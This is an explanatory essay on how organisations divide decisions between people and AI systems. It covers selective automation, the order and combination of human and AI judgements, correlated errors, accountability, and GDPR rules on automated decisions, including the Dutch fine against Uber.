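Bail decisions are harder to study because the decision determines which results anyone can observe. A judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released, and an algorithm trained on past cases can make the same prediction. But the records show what happened only for the defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that defendant would have committed a crime. The judge may also have noticed something in court that the data leave out, so jailed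 defendants may be more dangerous than released ones with the same record.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Both groups see similar defendants, so the researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released and have the algorithm jail the ten it rates as riskiest. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released. The number jailed has to be the same on both sides, because any judge can cut crime by jailing more people.

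In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are estimates, because no court had tried the policy. Jailing the same number of people but choosing them differently means releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The random assignment makes the estimates more believable, but how those defendants would have behaved is still unknown.

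### Prediction and judgement

A judge might also disagree with the algorithm because she cares more about violent crime than about theft, and a better forecast wouldn't change her mind. Deciding how much each outcome matters is judgement, which is different from prediction. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction and ask how this affects the value of judgement.

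Suppose the manufacturer can pay the €800 surcharge, the safe choice, or refuse it, the risky one. Compared with paying, refusing gains €800 if the supplier gives in and loses €1,000 if the supplier holds back a delivery. If the two reactions are equally likely, refusing loses €100 on average, so a firm that can't predict the reaction pays. A firm that can predict it perfectly refuses in the half of cases where the supplier will give in.

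Now suppose a successful refusal is sometimes worth €1,000 more than it seems, perhaps because other suppliers would then drop their own surcharges. The system misses this, but a person may notice it. If the firm can't predict whether the supplier will give in, a clerk who notices this should refuse, which gains the firm €400 on average. Her insight adds nothing when prediction is perfect, because the firm already refuses whenever the supplier will give in.

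In other cases a successful refusal is worth €1,000 less than it seems, perhaps because this supplier is the only one that can make the packaging for next year's product. If the firm can't predict whether the supplier will give in, spotting this hidden cost changes nothing, because the firm was going to pay anyway. If it can predict this perfectly, spotting the cost keeps it from making a successful refusal that would leave it €200 worse off. The supplier would have given in half the time, so spotting the cost is worth €100 on average.

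If the system can predict the supplier's reaction in a share e of cases, spotting an opportunity is worth (1 − e) × €400 and spotting a hidden cost is worth e × €100. Better prediction therefore makes spotting opportunities less valuable and spotting hidden costs more valuable. A firm that buys a forecasting system should want staff who can tell when a promising move is a mistake, and has less need for staff who find reasons to take a chance.

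*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a set of workshop slides by the same economists, applies the model to the claim that medicine should stop training radiologists. Better predictions from scans let doctors wait and see more often instead of ordering an invasive test, and the radiologist's judgement then matters most for the patients who shouldn't wait. The slides also cover the case where a person's judgement gets worse as she has to watch over more kinds of situation. It can then make sense to leave some situations to the machine even though she would have something to add, as with the clerk who has three hundred invoices a day.

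In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the three economists distinguish between cases where automating a prediction leads a firm to automate the whole decision and cases where it helps a person make the decision. Software can take over the whole decision only if someone has decided beforehand how much each outcome is worth, or is willing to let the software decide that too.

### The selective-automation rule

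Agarwal and colleagues, a different team despite the similar name, turn the principle that the more accurate party should decide into a rule for decisions with two possible answers. For example, a system might give each invoice a probability x that it contains an overcharge. The probability has to be *calibrated*, meaning that 80 percent of the invoices marked 0.8 contain one. If the system decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.8 it disputes the invoice and at x = 0.2 it pays, and in both cases it is right 80 percent of the time.

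V(x) is the corresponding chance that the clerk decides correctly when she sees the probability x and can also look into the invoice herself. The firm should automate the decision when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and otherwise leave it to her.

Here are two cases, with invented numbers for the clerk.

- **x = 0.95.** Of 100 such invoices, 95 contain an overcharge. The system disputes them all and is right 95 times. The clerk overrules it on 13 invoices, rightly on 3 and wrongly on 10, so she is right 88 times. The system should decide.
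- **x = 0.6.** Of 100 such invoices, 60 contain an overcharge. The system again disputes them all and is right 60 times. The clerk overrules it on 41, rightly on 23 and wrongly on 18, so she is right 65 times. She should decide.

The clerk gives up the invoices she gets right 88 percent of the time and keeps those she gets right 65 percent of the time. The best division depends on how her accuracy compares with the system's, so a firm that gave people the cases they handle best would get it backwards here.

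She could have been right 95 times in the first group by copying the system. Someone who weighed the system's probability correctly against her own evidence would never do worse than the system, because she would overrule it only with good enough reason. So if only accuracy matters, the only reason to automate is that people make mistakes when they use a prediction. If the firm also counts the cost of her time, it has a second reason.

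A firm can estimate V(x) from its own records if its staff already see calibrated probabilities and it later learns the right answers. It groups past cases by the probability shown and calculates how often staff were right in each group. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which other cases the firm has automated. If that holds, the firm can also use V(x) to predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried, such as hiding the system's prediction.

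### The fact-checking experiment

They tested the method on a database of 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 percent of them true. The AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the system's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20.

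Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the system alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, but which did better depended on how confident the system was. When it was completely unsure, at x = 0.5, participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the system. When it was confident, participants did worse than it would have done alone. The best policy was to automate decisions on statements with a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to give people the rest along with the system's prediction.

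In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement, for a total of 80,000 observations.

| Arrangement | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest and see the prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
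| People decide everything and see one of three signals, as with a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Selective automation did best. When people saw the prediction, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything. It also reduced the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

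Showing people the AI's prediction in the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The system is unsure in those cases, so its prediction is of little use to them. When people had to decide every case, seeing the prediction added about 3.5 points. An organisation that must keep people in charge of every case therefore has good reason to show them the predictions, but one that can automate the cases where the AI is confident gains almost nothing from showing people its predictions in the rest.

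People did worse than the system on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted themselves too much. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The causes may differ among professionals, since an earlier experiment with radiologists found distrust of the AI but no overconfidence.

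Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. But this only modestly reduced the quality of their own information, so hiding the prediction to keep them working would have done more harm than good. The deliberately weakened AI systems in the model of Athey and colleagues would have been a poor choice for this task.

The August 2026 version adds an estimate for a much stronger system, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which judged 86.4 percent of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. With Sol, the best policy would leave 13.9 percent of the statements to people, compared with 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's prediction, they would be right 83 percent of the time, which is worse than letting Sol decide alone. In the same calculation for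 GPT-4o, giving people the final decision helped slightly.

Nobody has tested the Sol figures on people. They depend on the assumption that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's, but a clerk who had watched a system succeed for months might overrule it less often. The participants were also amateurs judging politically neutral statements, so a firm that handles invoices or medical scans would have to estimate its own cut-offs instead of using 0.33 and 0.69.

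### Agreeing on what counts as a correct decision

Each of these comparisons needs an answer key, and even the fact-checking database's key was imperfect. When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the key, they found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. As AI systems improve, faults in the key may account for more of the measured difference between people and machines.

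*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the conditions behind Meehl's result. There must be only a few possible outcomes, a machine must be able to read the data, and the score must be an average over many cases. It isn't surprising that statistics win under these conditions, because an expert with the same recorded facts as a formula can't beat a rule that always predicts the most common outcome for those facts. She can do better only if she knows something that isn't in the record.

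Many decisions in organisations don't meet these conditions. The supply contract allows "reasonable" surcharges, and two honest buyers could disagree about whether €800 is reasonable. Even when a right answer exists, the firm may never learn it. An overcharge that it pays without question looks the same in the accounts as a fair bill, so the firm has the same problem as a court that can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

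The measure also has to reflect how much each kind of mistake matters. In the example at x = 0.95, the system disputes 5 fair invoices, while the clerk disputes 2 and pays 10 overcharges. If each mistake costs €800, the system's mistakes cost €4,000 and the clerk's cost €9,600. But if a wrongful dispute makes suppliers hold back deliveries and costs more than about €2,670, while an overcharge still costs €800, the clerk's mistakes cost less in total, even though she makes more of them.

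Those who want to give each decision to whichever decides it more accurately reply that the firm should then measure what it cares about. The method of Agarwal and colleagues also works for goals other than the share of correct answers, including the effort people spend, as long as the firm can observe the result and the result depends only on the probability people see. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument about bail. They considered that judges might care about violent crime or racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime while also narrowing racial disparities. A vague appeal to other values therefore isn't enough to defend the judges' decisions.

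Supporters of this view can also point out that keeping people in charge is a choice that needs defending. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, argues that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day. An organisation can detect such inconsistency without knowing the correct answers. If one clerk pays an invoice and another disputes the same invoice, one of them is wrong about whether it contains an overcharge. A firm that can't measure accuracy has no evidence that its staff decide well.

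The first reply is strong when the dispute is about what will happen and the firm can check afterwards. The second removes the presumption in favour of people but doesn't justify giving the decision to the AI system, which could treat every invoice consistently and still be wrong about all of them. Neither reply helps when people agree about the consequences but disagree about their value. Some would also reject accuracy as the test for decisions about someone's liberty, even if everyone agreed on how to measure it.

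Whoever sets the measure has some of the real authority over the decision. If the finance director raises her estimate of the cost of a wrongful dispute from €2,000 to €3,000, the invoices at x = 0.95 pass from the system to the clerk, although each decides as accurately as before.

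## The view that human and AI judgements should be combined by design

Some organisation theorists consider it wasteful for a firm to give each invoice to either a person or an AI system, whichever decides it better, because the firm then makes no use of the other's judgement. People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's, and even the less accurate one may have something to add. On this view, the order in which they judge a case and the rule that combines their answers matter as much as which of them is more accurate.

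The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who helped found both the modern study of organisations and the field of AI. Simon argued that people have *bounded rationality*, meaning that they lack the information, attention and time to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. An organisation overcomes some of these limits by splitting a problem among many people and passing their results along, which makes it a system for processing information. *Making Choices Rational* traces how organisation theory and AI research both came to describe decisions as calculations that serve a given purpose.

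Under this description, an AI system is one more processor in the organisation, with its own limits. It can read every contract the manufacturer has signed, but it has no record of what the buyer promised the supplier over lunch. The description fits less well when the firm hasn't yet decided on its goals, because there is then no given purpose to serve.

### Choosing a structure

Shrestha and colleagues compare people and AI on five factors and use these factors to choose between delegating a decision fully to AI, having people and AI work on it in sequence, and aggregating their judgements.

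- **Specificity of the search space** is how precisely the firm can say what the options are and what makes one better. "Match this invoice to the contract price" is specific, and "decide whether to keep this supplier" is not. People cope better with loose questions.
- **Interpretability** is whether anyone can explain how the decision came about. A complex model may give no usable reasons. People do give reasons, though sometimes they invent them afterwards.
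- **Size of the alternative set** is the number of options. Software can compare 10,000 suppliers by the same standard, while a buyer might manage ten.
- **Speed** favours AI, which loses less accuracy than a person does when time is short.
- **Replicability** is whether the same case gets the same answer twice. People vary with their experience and mood. Conventional scoring software doesn't, but an AI agent built on a language model can.

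A fraud check on a card payment suits full delegation because the question is specific, the answer is needed in less than a second and no customer is waiting for an explanation. Choosing a new supplier from 10,000 is better done in sequence, with AI drawing up a shortlist and a buyer making the final choice, which is less precisely defined. If people and AI can both judge the whole question and there is time, the firm can aggregate their answers. The factors don't settle cases in which they conflict, such as a decision that must be both instant and easy to explain.

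Phanish Puranam, a professor of strategy at INSEAD, treats the person and the algorithm as a small organisation in *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making As an Organization Design Problem*. Whoever designs it has to divide the task, assign the parts, and decide who gets which information and rewards and who handles exceptions. As he explains in Quality Digest, the two can specialise in different tasks or do the same one, and they can work in sequence or in parallel, which makes four forms. For the disputed surcharge, they might look like this:

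| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Different tasks** | The system checks the prices, then the clerk judges whether the surcharge is reasonable | The system checks the prices while the clerk asks the warehouse about the delivery |
| **Same task** | The system decides what to pay, then the clerk decides again with its answer in front of her | Each decides what to pay, and a rule combines the answers |

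Puranam recommends that people and algorithms specialise when one is clearly better at part of the task. He would leave sales calls to people and comparisons of companies' financial results to algorithms. He also classifies how each can learn, since a design that works well now affects what they learn for later decisions.

### Requiring both to approve, or either one

Suppose the manufacturer screens new suppliers, half of whom are good. A buyer accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. An AI system accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, so it is more accurate with both groups.

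*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising fallible judges like these. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If the buyer and the system judge independently, a hierarchy accepts 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the good suppliers and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of the bad ones. A polyarchy rejects a supplier only if both judges do, so it accepts 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 98 percent of the good suppliers and 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 percent of the bad ones.

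| Who decides | Good suppliers accepted | Bad suppliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 80% | 30% |
| AI alone | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 72% | 6% |
| Either can approve | 98% | 44% |

Neither combination is better than the AI system in both columns, so the choice depends on how much each mistake costs. The firm should require both approvals if a bad supplier costs more than about 1.3 times what a good one brings in. It should accept either approval if a bad supplier costs less than a third of that amount. Between those two points, it should let the AI system decide alone. The buyer is worse than the AI system at judging both good and bad suppliers, but her judgement is still useful outside that middle range.

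The order of independent judges in a hierarchy does not affect which suppliers get through, but it does affect how many the buyer has to review. She has to review every supplier if she goes first, but only 55 in every 100 if the AI system goes first, because it rejects the rest.

A larger group can do better still. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees to the comparison and asked how many members they should have and how many should have to agree, given that each evaluation costs something. If a second buyer, as good a judge as the first, joins the first buyer and the AI system, and two votes out of three are enough to accept a supplier, the committee accepts 93 percent of the good suppliers and 17 percent of the bad ones. Both rates are better than the AI system's own, although both buyers are worse judges than it is. The firm must still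 decide whether the improvement is worth two buyers' time.

### When both make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the judges err independently. If the AI system learned from the buyer's past decisions, or if both trust the same brochure, their errors are *correlated*, and a bad supplier that fools one will probably fool the other.

With complete overlap, the buyer accepts every bad supplier that the system accepts, and the system accepts every good supplier that she accepts. The table shows how this changes the results.

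| Overlap between the two judges | Both must approve (good, bad) | Either can approve (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72%, 6% | 98%, 44% |
| Halfway to complete | 76%, 13% | 94%, 37% |
| Complete | 80%, 20% | 90%, 30% |

If the buyer makes every mistake the AI system makes, and others too, the firm should rely on the AI system alone, whatever the two kinds of mistake cost. Requiring both approvals would let through just as many bad suppliers and lose more good ones, while accepting either approval would add bad suppliers and gain no good ones. When the overlap in mistakes is halfway to complete, requiring both approvals is worthwhile only if a bad supplier costs more than twice what a good one brings in.

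Overlap causes further errors when a person combines the evidence in her head. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies *correlation neglect*, in which people treat an AI recommendation as fresh evidence even though it draws on facts they already have. Suppose a clerk starts out thinking an invoice is equally likely to be right or wrong. She reads the contract, which makes an overcharge four times as likely as not. She then phones the buyer, who remembers agreeing to cover fuel costs, and this divides the odds of an overcharge by six. The odds are now 4 to 6, a 40 percent chance of an overcharge, so she should pay.

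The AI system has read only the contract, and reports an 80 percent chance of an overcharge. This gives her no new information. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 6, or 73 percent. She would then dispute a bill that she would have correctly paid without the system.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI system's information that is redundant given what the person knows. Their model has three patterns:

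- When overlap is low, even a weak AI system helps the person.
- When overlap is intermediate, a weak system makes her decisions worse, so the firm should withhold its advice until the system is good enough to outweigh the double-counting.
- When overlap is high, advice never pays. The firm should let her decide alone until the system is good enough to decide alone.

If the system draws on a fixed pool of sources, overlap stays roughly constant as the system improves. A more powerful model reading the same contracts therefore won't help a manufacturer with this problem much, and the manufacturer should look for a system that has different information. In all three patterns, AI ends up deciding alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep a person in charge of combining the evidence.

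A fixed rule could account for the overlap, but the firm would need to know how large it is. Amin and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues (2025) that, except under restrictive conditions, nobody can combine two calibrated predictions into a better one without data on how they vary together. The firm therefore needs records of the clerk's and the system's judgements on the same invoices, not just a separate accuracy score for each.

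Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. If the committee of three consists of the buyer and two identical copies of the system, the copies always agree, so the buyer's vote never changes the result and the firm is in effect relying on one judge.

The same can happen across an industry. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that when firms use copies of the same AI agent, its mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose ten manufacturers each have a 20 percent chance of accepting a particular bad supplier. On average two of them accept it, whether they judge independently or use the same system. But the chance that all ten accept it is about one in ten million if they judge independently, and one in five if they use the same system. If a shared system wrongly rejects a good supplier, every manufacturer turns it away. When buyers judge independently, a supplier that one wrongly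 rejects can try the next, which is why Sah and Stiglitz compared markets to polyarchies.

Hadfield and Koh's example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which about $1 trillion of share value disappeared within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The traders weren't all running the same model, so the crash is better evidence about different programs that react alike than about copies of one model.

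### Who should check last

In a chain of checks, a later judge can correct an earlier one's mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, finds that the best order depends only on the chance that each judge corrects an existing error divided by the chance that the judge introduces a new one. The judge with the highest ratio should go last.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 payment decisions are initially wrong. The AI system corrects 80 percent of the wrong decisions it reviews and makes 10 percent of the right ones wrong, so the ratio of the two rates is 8. The clerk corrects 60 percent and makes 4 percent wrong, a ratio of 15. If the system goes first, it leaves 60 of the original mistakes and makes 70 new ones, for a total of 130. The clerk then leaves 52 of those and makes about 35 new ones.

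| Arrangement | Mistakes after the first check | Mistakes after the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 148 | – |
| AI alone | 130 | – |
| Clerk, then AI | 148 | 115 |
| AI, then clerk | 130 | 87 |

The AI system is more accurate than the clerk when each works alone, but the clerk should still make the final decision. She corrects fewer mistakes than the AI system does, but she also introduces fewer new ones. This matters most at the last step, because nobody checks the decision afterwards.

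The rule follows from a little algebra. Let c be the share of errors a judge corrects and n the share of right decisions the judge changes to wrong ones. If x is the error rate before a check, the rate afterwards is x(1 − c) + (1 − x)n. Applying this twice in each order shows that the final error rate is lower by n₁c₂ − n₂c₁ when judge 1 goes before judge 2. This difference is positive when c₂/n₂ is greater than c₁/n₁. It does not depend on x, so the best order is the same whatever a department's starting error rate.

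Correlated errors reduce the benefit here too. Suppose the clerk corrects only 20 percent of the old mistakes that the AI system missed, because she and the system tend to make mistakes on the same invoices. Her check then removes 19 of the system's 130 mistakes instead of 43.

As AI improves, the best order can reverse. If a new version of the system spoils only 4 percent of right decisions, its ratio rises to 20 and it should go last. The pair then makes 64 mistakes, compared with 72 if the clerk goes last. Suppose a later version corrects 95 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of right decisions. Alone it leaves 22 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If the clerk checks its work, she corrects 13 of them but makes 39 new ones, so the total rises to 48. At her rates, a final check adds more mistakes than it removes whenever fewer than 6.25 percent of the decisions that reach her are wrong. If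 she goes first instead, the total falls to 16, but she has to read 1,000 invoices to prevent six mistakes.

Hadfield and Koh think a person is likely to judge last today, but they don't think this is inevitable, and they ask how much efficiency firms would lose if law or custom reserved the final decision for people. In this example, the loss is 8 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions with the first new version and 32 with the second. Zhong also expects AI's generative abilities to make it more likely to judge last, and warns of *hallucination*, when a system presents something false as fact. Some mistakes cost far more than others, so a clerk who wrongly disputes 39 small invoices may still be worth keeping if she also stops one €2 million payment to a supplier that doesn't exist.

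The ratio applies to decisions with two possible answers, one of which is known to be right. Order works differently when the two parties have to search for a solution, as in designing a product. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) simulates such searches. When the AI agent went first, it produced more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the simulated person used, because she paid attention mostly to recent ones. When a strong person went first, the AI agent remembered and built on everything she had found, and the average result was better than the best result when the AI agent went first. A weak person followed by an AI agent without memory did worst. The study represents people with a few equations about memory and search, so its results justify testing the order in a real firm but not yet choosing one.

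### Averages and votes

Computer scientists call a decision that combines several judgements an *ensemble*. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Ensembles* (2023) that a human-AI ensemble can work even when neither party has a clear advantage and neither is accurate enough alone. Most other forms of collaboration give each party the work it does better, so they help little in such cases, and firms tend to leave the decision entirely to people.

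The argument starts from a mathematical identity. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the average. Suppose the clerk would pay €10,000 and the AI system €10,800, so the firm pays the average, €10,400. If the right amount turns out to be €10,300, the individual errors are €300 and €500, and their average square is 170,000. The diversity is 160,000. Subtracting it leaves a squared error of 10,000, so the firm's error is €100, smaller than either individual error.

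But if the right amount is €10,000, the average is €400 too high and the clerk alone would have been right. The average of several estimates is never further off than those estimates are on average, but it can be further off than the best of them. A firm that already knows who is best for a given kind of invoice may therefore do worse by averaging.

Choudhary and colleagues expect a mixed ensemble to do better than a group of people or a group of AI systems if there is enough recorded data for the AI system to do better than chance and people know something relevant that the system can't access. Hiring meets both conditions, because the system can learn from résumés and an interviewer notices how a candidate behaves. Dynamic pricing fails the second condition, since almost everything relevant is in the data. Sales forecasts for a completely new product fail the first.

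The pricing case relies on theorems showing that, with enough data, some neural network can match any other way of predicting from the same data. The theorems don't provide a way to find that network, and until a firm finds it, a person with no private information might still improve the result. She may not be able to do so for long, though, because the tools for tuning networks keep getting better.

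Adding AI to a team also changes which people are worth keeping. If two managers make much the same mistakes, the firm can replace one with an AI system and lose little, but if their mistakes differ, it should keep both and add the system. The more accurate manager isn't always the one to keep, because the other's mistakes may be less like the AI system's.

To preserve these differences, Choudhary and colleagues recommend that the person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and that a third person or a rule combines the two. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, however, people who had to decide every case did better when they saw the AI prediction. The findings are compatible because hiding the prediction wastes information when the person's answer is final, while showing it first risks counting it twice when a rule will add it later.

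An ensemble lets the firm see what the person and the AI would each have decided alone. Where the firm later learns the right answer, it can check every month whether combining the two judgements is still worthwhile, and stop if it isn't. However, a person has to judge every case in full, which selective automation avoids.

Choudhary and colleagues present a theory of what should work, and in 2023 they could not point to widespread use. They acknowledge that some decisions, such as choosing a chief executive or a company to acquire, happen too rarely to supply the data the method needs, and that above a certain level, more accuracy may have no economic value. Averaging needs numbers or votes, and there is no agreed method for averaging a clerk's letter to a supplier with one that a language model wrote.

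### Effort, incentives and responsibility

Sah and Stiglitz's calculation treats each judge's accuracy as fixed, so it leaves out effort crowd-out. Suppose the buyer checks less carefully because she relies on the AI system, and starts accepting 90 percent of the good suppliers and 60 percent of the bad ones. Requiring both approvals now lets through 12 percent of the bad suppliers, twice as many as the firm expected when it measured her working alone. Choudhary and colleagues suggest the opposite could happen, because people might learn more when they work next to a machine that could replace them, but they leave this for future research.

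In Zhong's model, people at early stages put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people at later stages put in more and concentrate on not introducing new ones. If AI takes over the last position, the clerk moves to an earlier one, where the model predicts she will put in less effort. A firm that compares the two orders using her accuracy when she decides last will therefore overestimate what she contributes when she goes first.

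The models of averaging also assume that everyone reports an honest opinion. Suppose the clerk wants the firm to pay €10,000 and expects the AI system to estimate €10,800. If she reports €9,200, the average is €10,000. Simple voting between two options prevents this kind of exaggeration, but it discards what she knows about the amount. An AI system that always reports its real estimate makes it easier for her to skew the average, because she can predict the estimate she has to offset.

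None of the formulas has a term for who is accountable for the result. When two approvals are needed, the buyer can say that she relied on the system, and the manager who installed it can say that the buyer signed. With averaging, if the supplier asks why the firm paid €10,400, nobody can say that they judged it to be the right amount.

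## The view that people must keep the final decision

Some management scholars, lawyers and legislators think that a person should make the final decision, at least when it seriously affects someone. They argue that somebody has to choose what the organisation is trying to achieve, and somebody has to answer for what it does. This argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI systems.

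### Choosing what to aim for

Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020), in *Insights from "The Machine Stops"*, begin with a 1909 story by E. M. Forster. Its characters live underground, depend on a worldwide machine for everything, and are helpless when it breaks down. The three scholars read the story using the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between *formal rationality*, which means using rules and calculation to reach a given end, and *substantive rationality*, which means judging the ends themselves against one's values. They call algorithms "supercarriers" of formal rationality. They worry that the more an organisation decides by algorithm, the less often anyone in it asks what the decisions are for.

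Suppose the AI system calculates that fuel prices don't justify the €800 surcharge and recommends refusing it. The clerk remembers that the supplier, a family business, kept delivering through a strike last winter, and she asks whether her firm wants to be a customer that quarrels over €800. Nobody had told the system to consider that question, and she didn't need a better estimate than the system's to raise it.

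Agrawal and colleagues also leave judgement to people, but in a narrower sense. Once a person has put a value on each outcome, software can apply those values to a million invoices. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, 2022) argues that calculation replaces judgement rather than performing it. One reason to agree is that people often discover what they value only when a particular case troubles them. If a bank turns its lending policy into a minimum score, its staff meet fewer such cases and may stop asking whom the bank ought to lend to, even though nobody decided to drop the question.

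The argument is weaker for routine work. A clerk with three hundred invoices a day isn't reflecting on her firm's purposes, and few of the invoices call for it. It is also less obvious than in 2020 that software can't raise such questions, since a language model given the facts about the strike could write a good paragraph on loyalty to suppliers. Defenders of human judgement can reply that the model has no stake in the answer and won't have to deal with the supplier afterwards. That may be true, but it doesn't change the €800 the supplier receives. The argument gives a firm good reason to have people set the aims, look at unusual cases and reconsider the rules from time to time, but much less reason to have a person sign every payment.

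### Someone who can answer for the decision

A training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979 has become a slogan for the accountability argument. Its message is that nobody can hold a computer accountable, so it must never make a management decision.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability more precisely, as a relationship between someone who acts and a forum, such as a court, a board or a regulator. The person has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. If the clerk refuses the surcharge, the finance director can ask her why, decide that her reasons were poor and stop her handling invoices.

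An AI system can explain its decision, but the explanation may not match how it reached the decision. A bigger problem is that the firm can't punish the system. It can retrain the system or switch it off, which may prevent the next mistake better than disciplining a clerk would. But when a person is punished, the injured party also sees that someone did wrong and has to answer for it, and retraining software doesn't achieve that. So the accountability argument is strongest when a decision wrongs somebody, as when a firm dismisses an employee for a fraud she didn't commit. It has little force when the firm harms only itself, for example by ordering too much packaging.

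### Decisions "solely" by machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, turns part of this argument into a legal right. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Organisations that use an exception must still protect the people affected, who can ask for human intervention, give their own view and challenge the result. Only individuals have this right, so an employee dismissed by software can invoke it, but a packaging company can't invoke it over a refused surcharge.

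The rule's reach depends largely on the word "solely". A firm might try to escape the rule by dividing the work with another company, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a division of work in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. In the language of delegation theory, the court looked at who had real authority and gave little weight to who had formal authority. It didn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the rule to apply.

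A firm might also have a person approve the software's proposals at the end of the process. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, helps organisations work out when that person makes a real difference. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it. The final guidance followed in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that reviewers must consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use.

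The Dutch authority considers a decision human when the reviewer can overrule the system, sometimes does, and looks beyond the data on the screen. Recht's analysis supports the last condition, since a reviewer limited to the formula's data can rarely improve on the formula.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that cut off drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. Reuters reporter Toby Sterling calls it the second-largest GDPR fine so far in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The largest, against Meta, was for transferring data to the United States, so Uber's is the largest for automated decisions.

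Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to track drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The software suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud. Sterling's examples are taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips the driver didn't mean to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch authority's statement that "There was no human assessment here." The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and said that the violations have since stopped.

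The case took six years. More than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which went to the French regulator in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land calculates that this one is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion.

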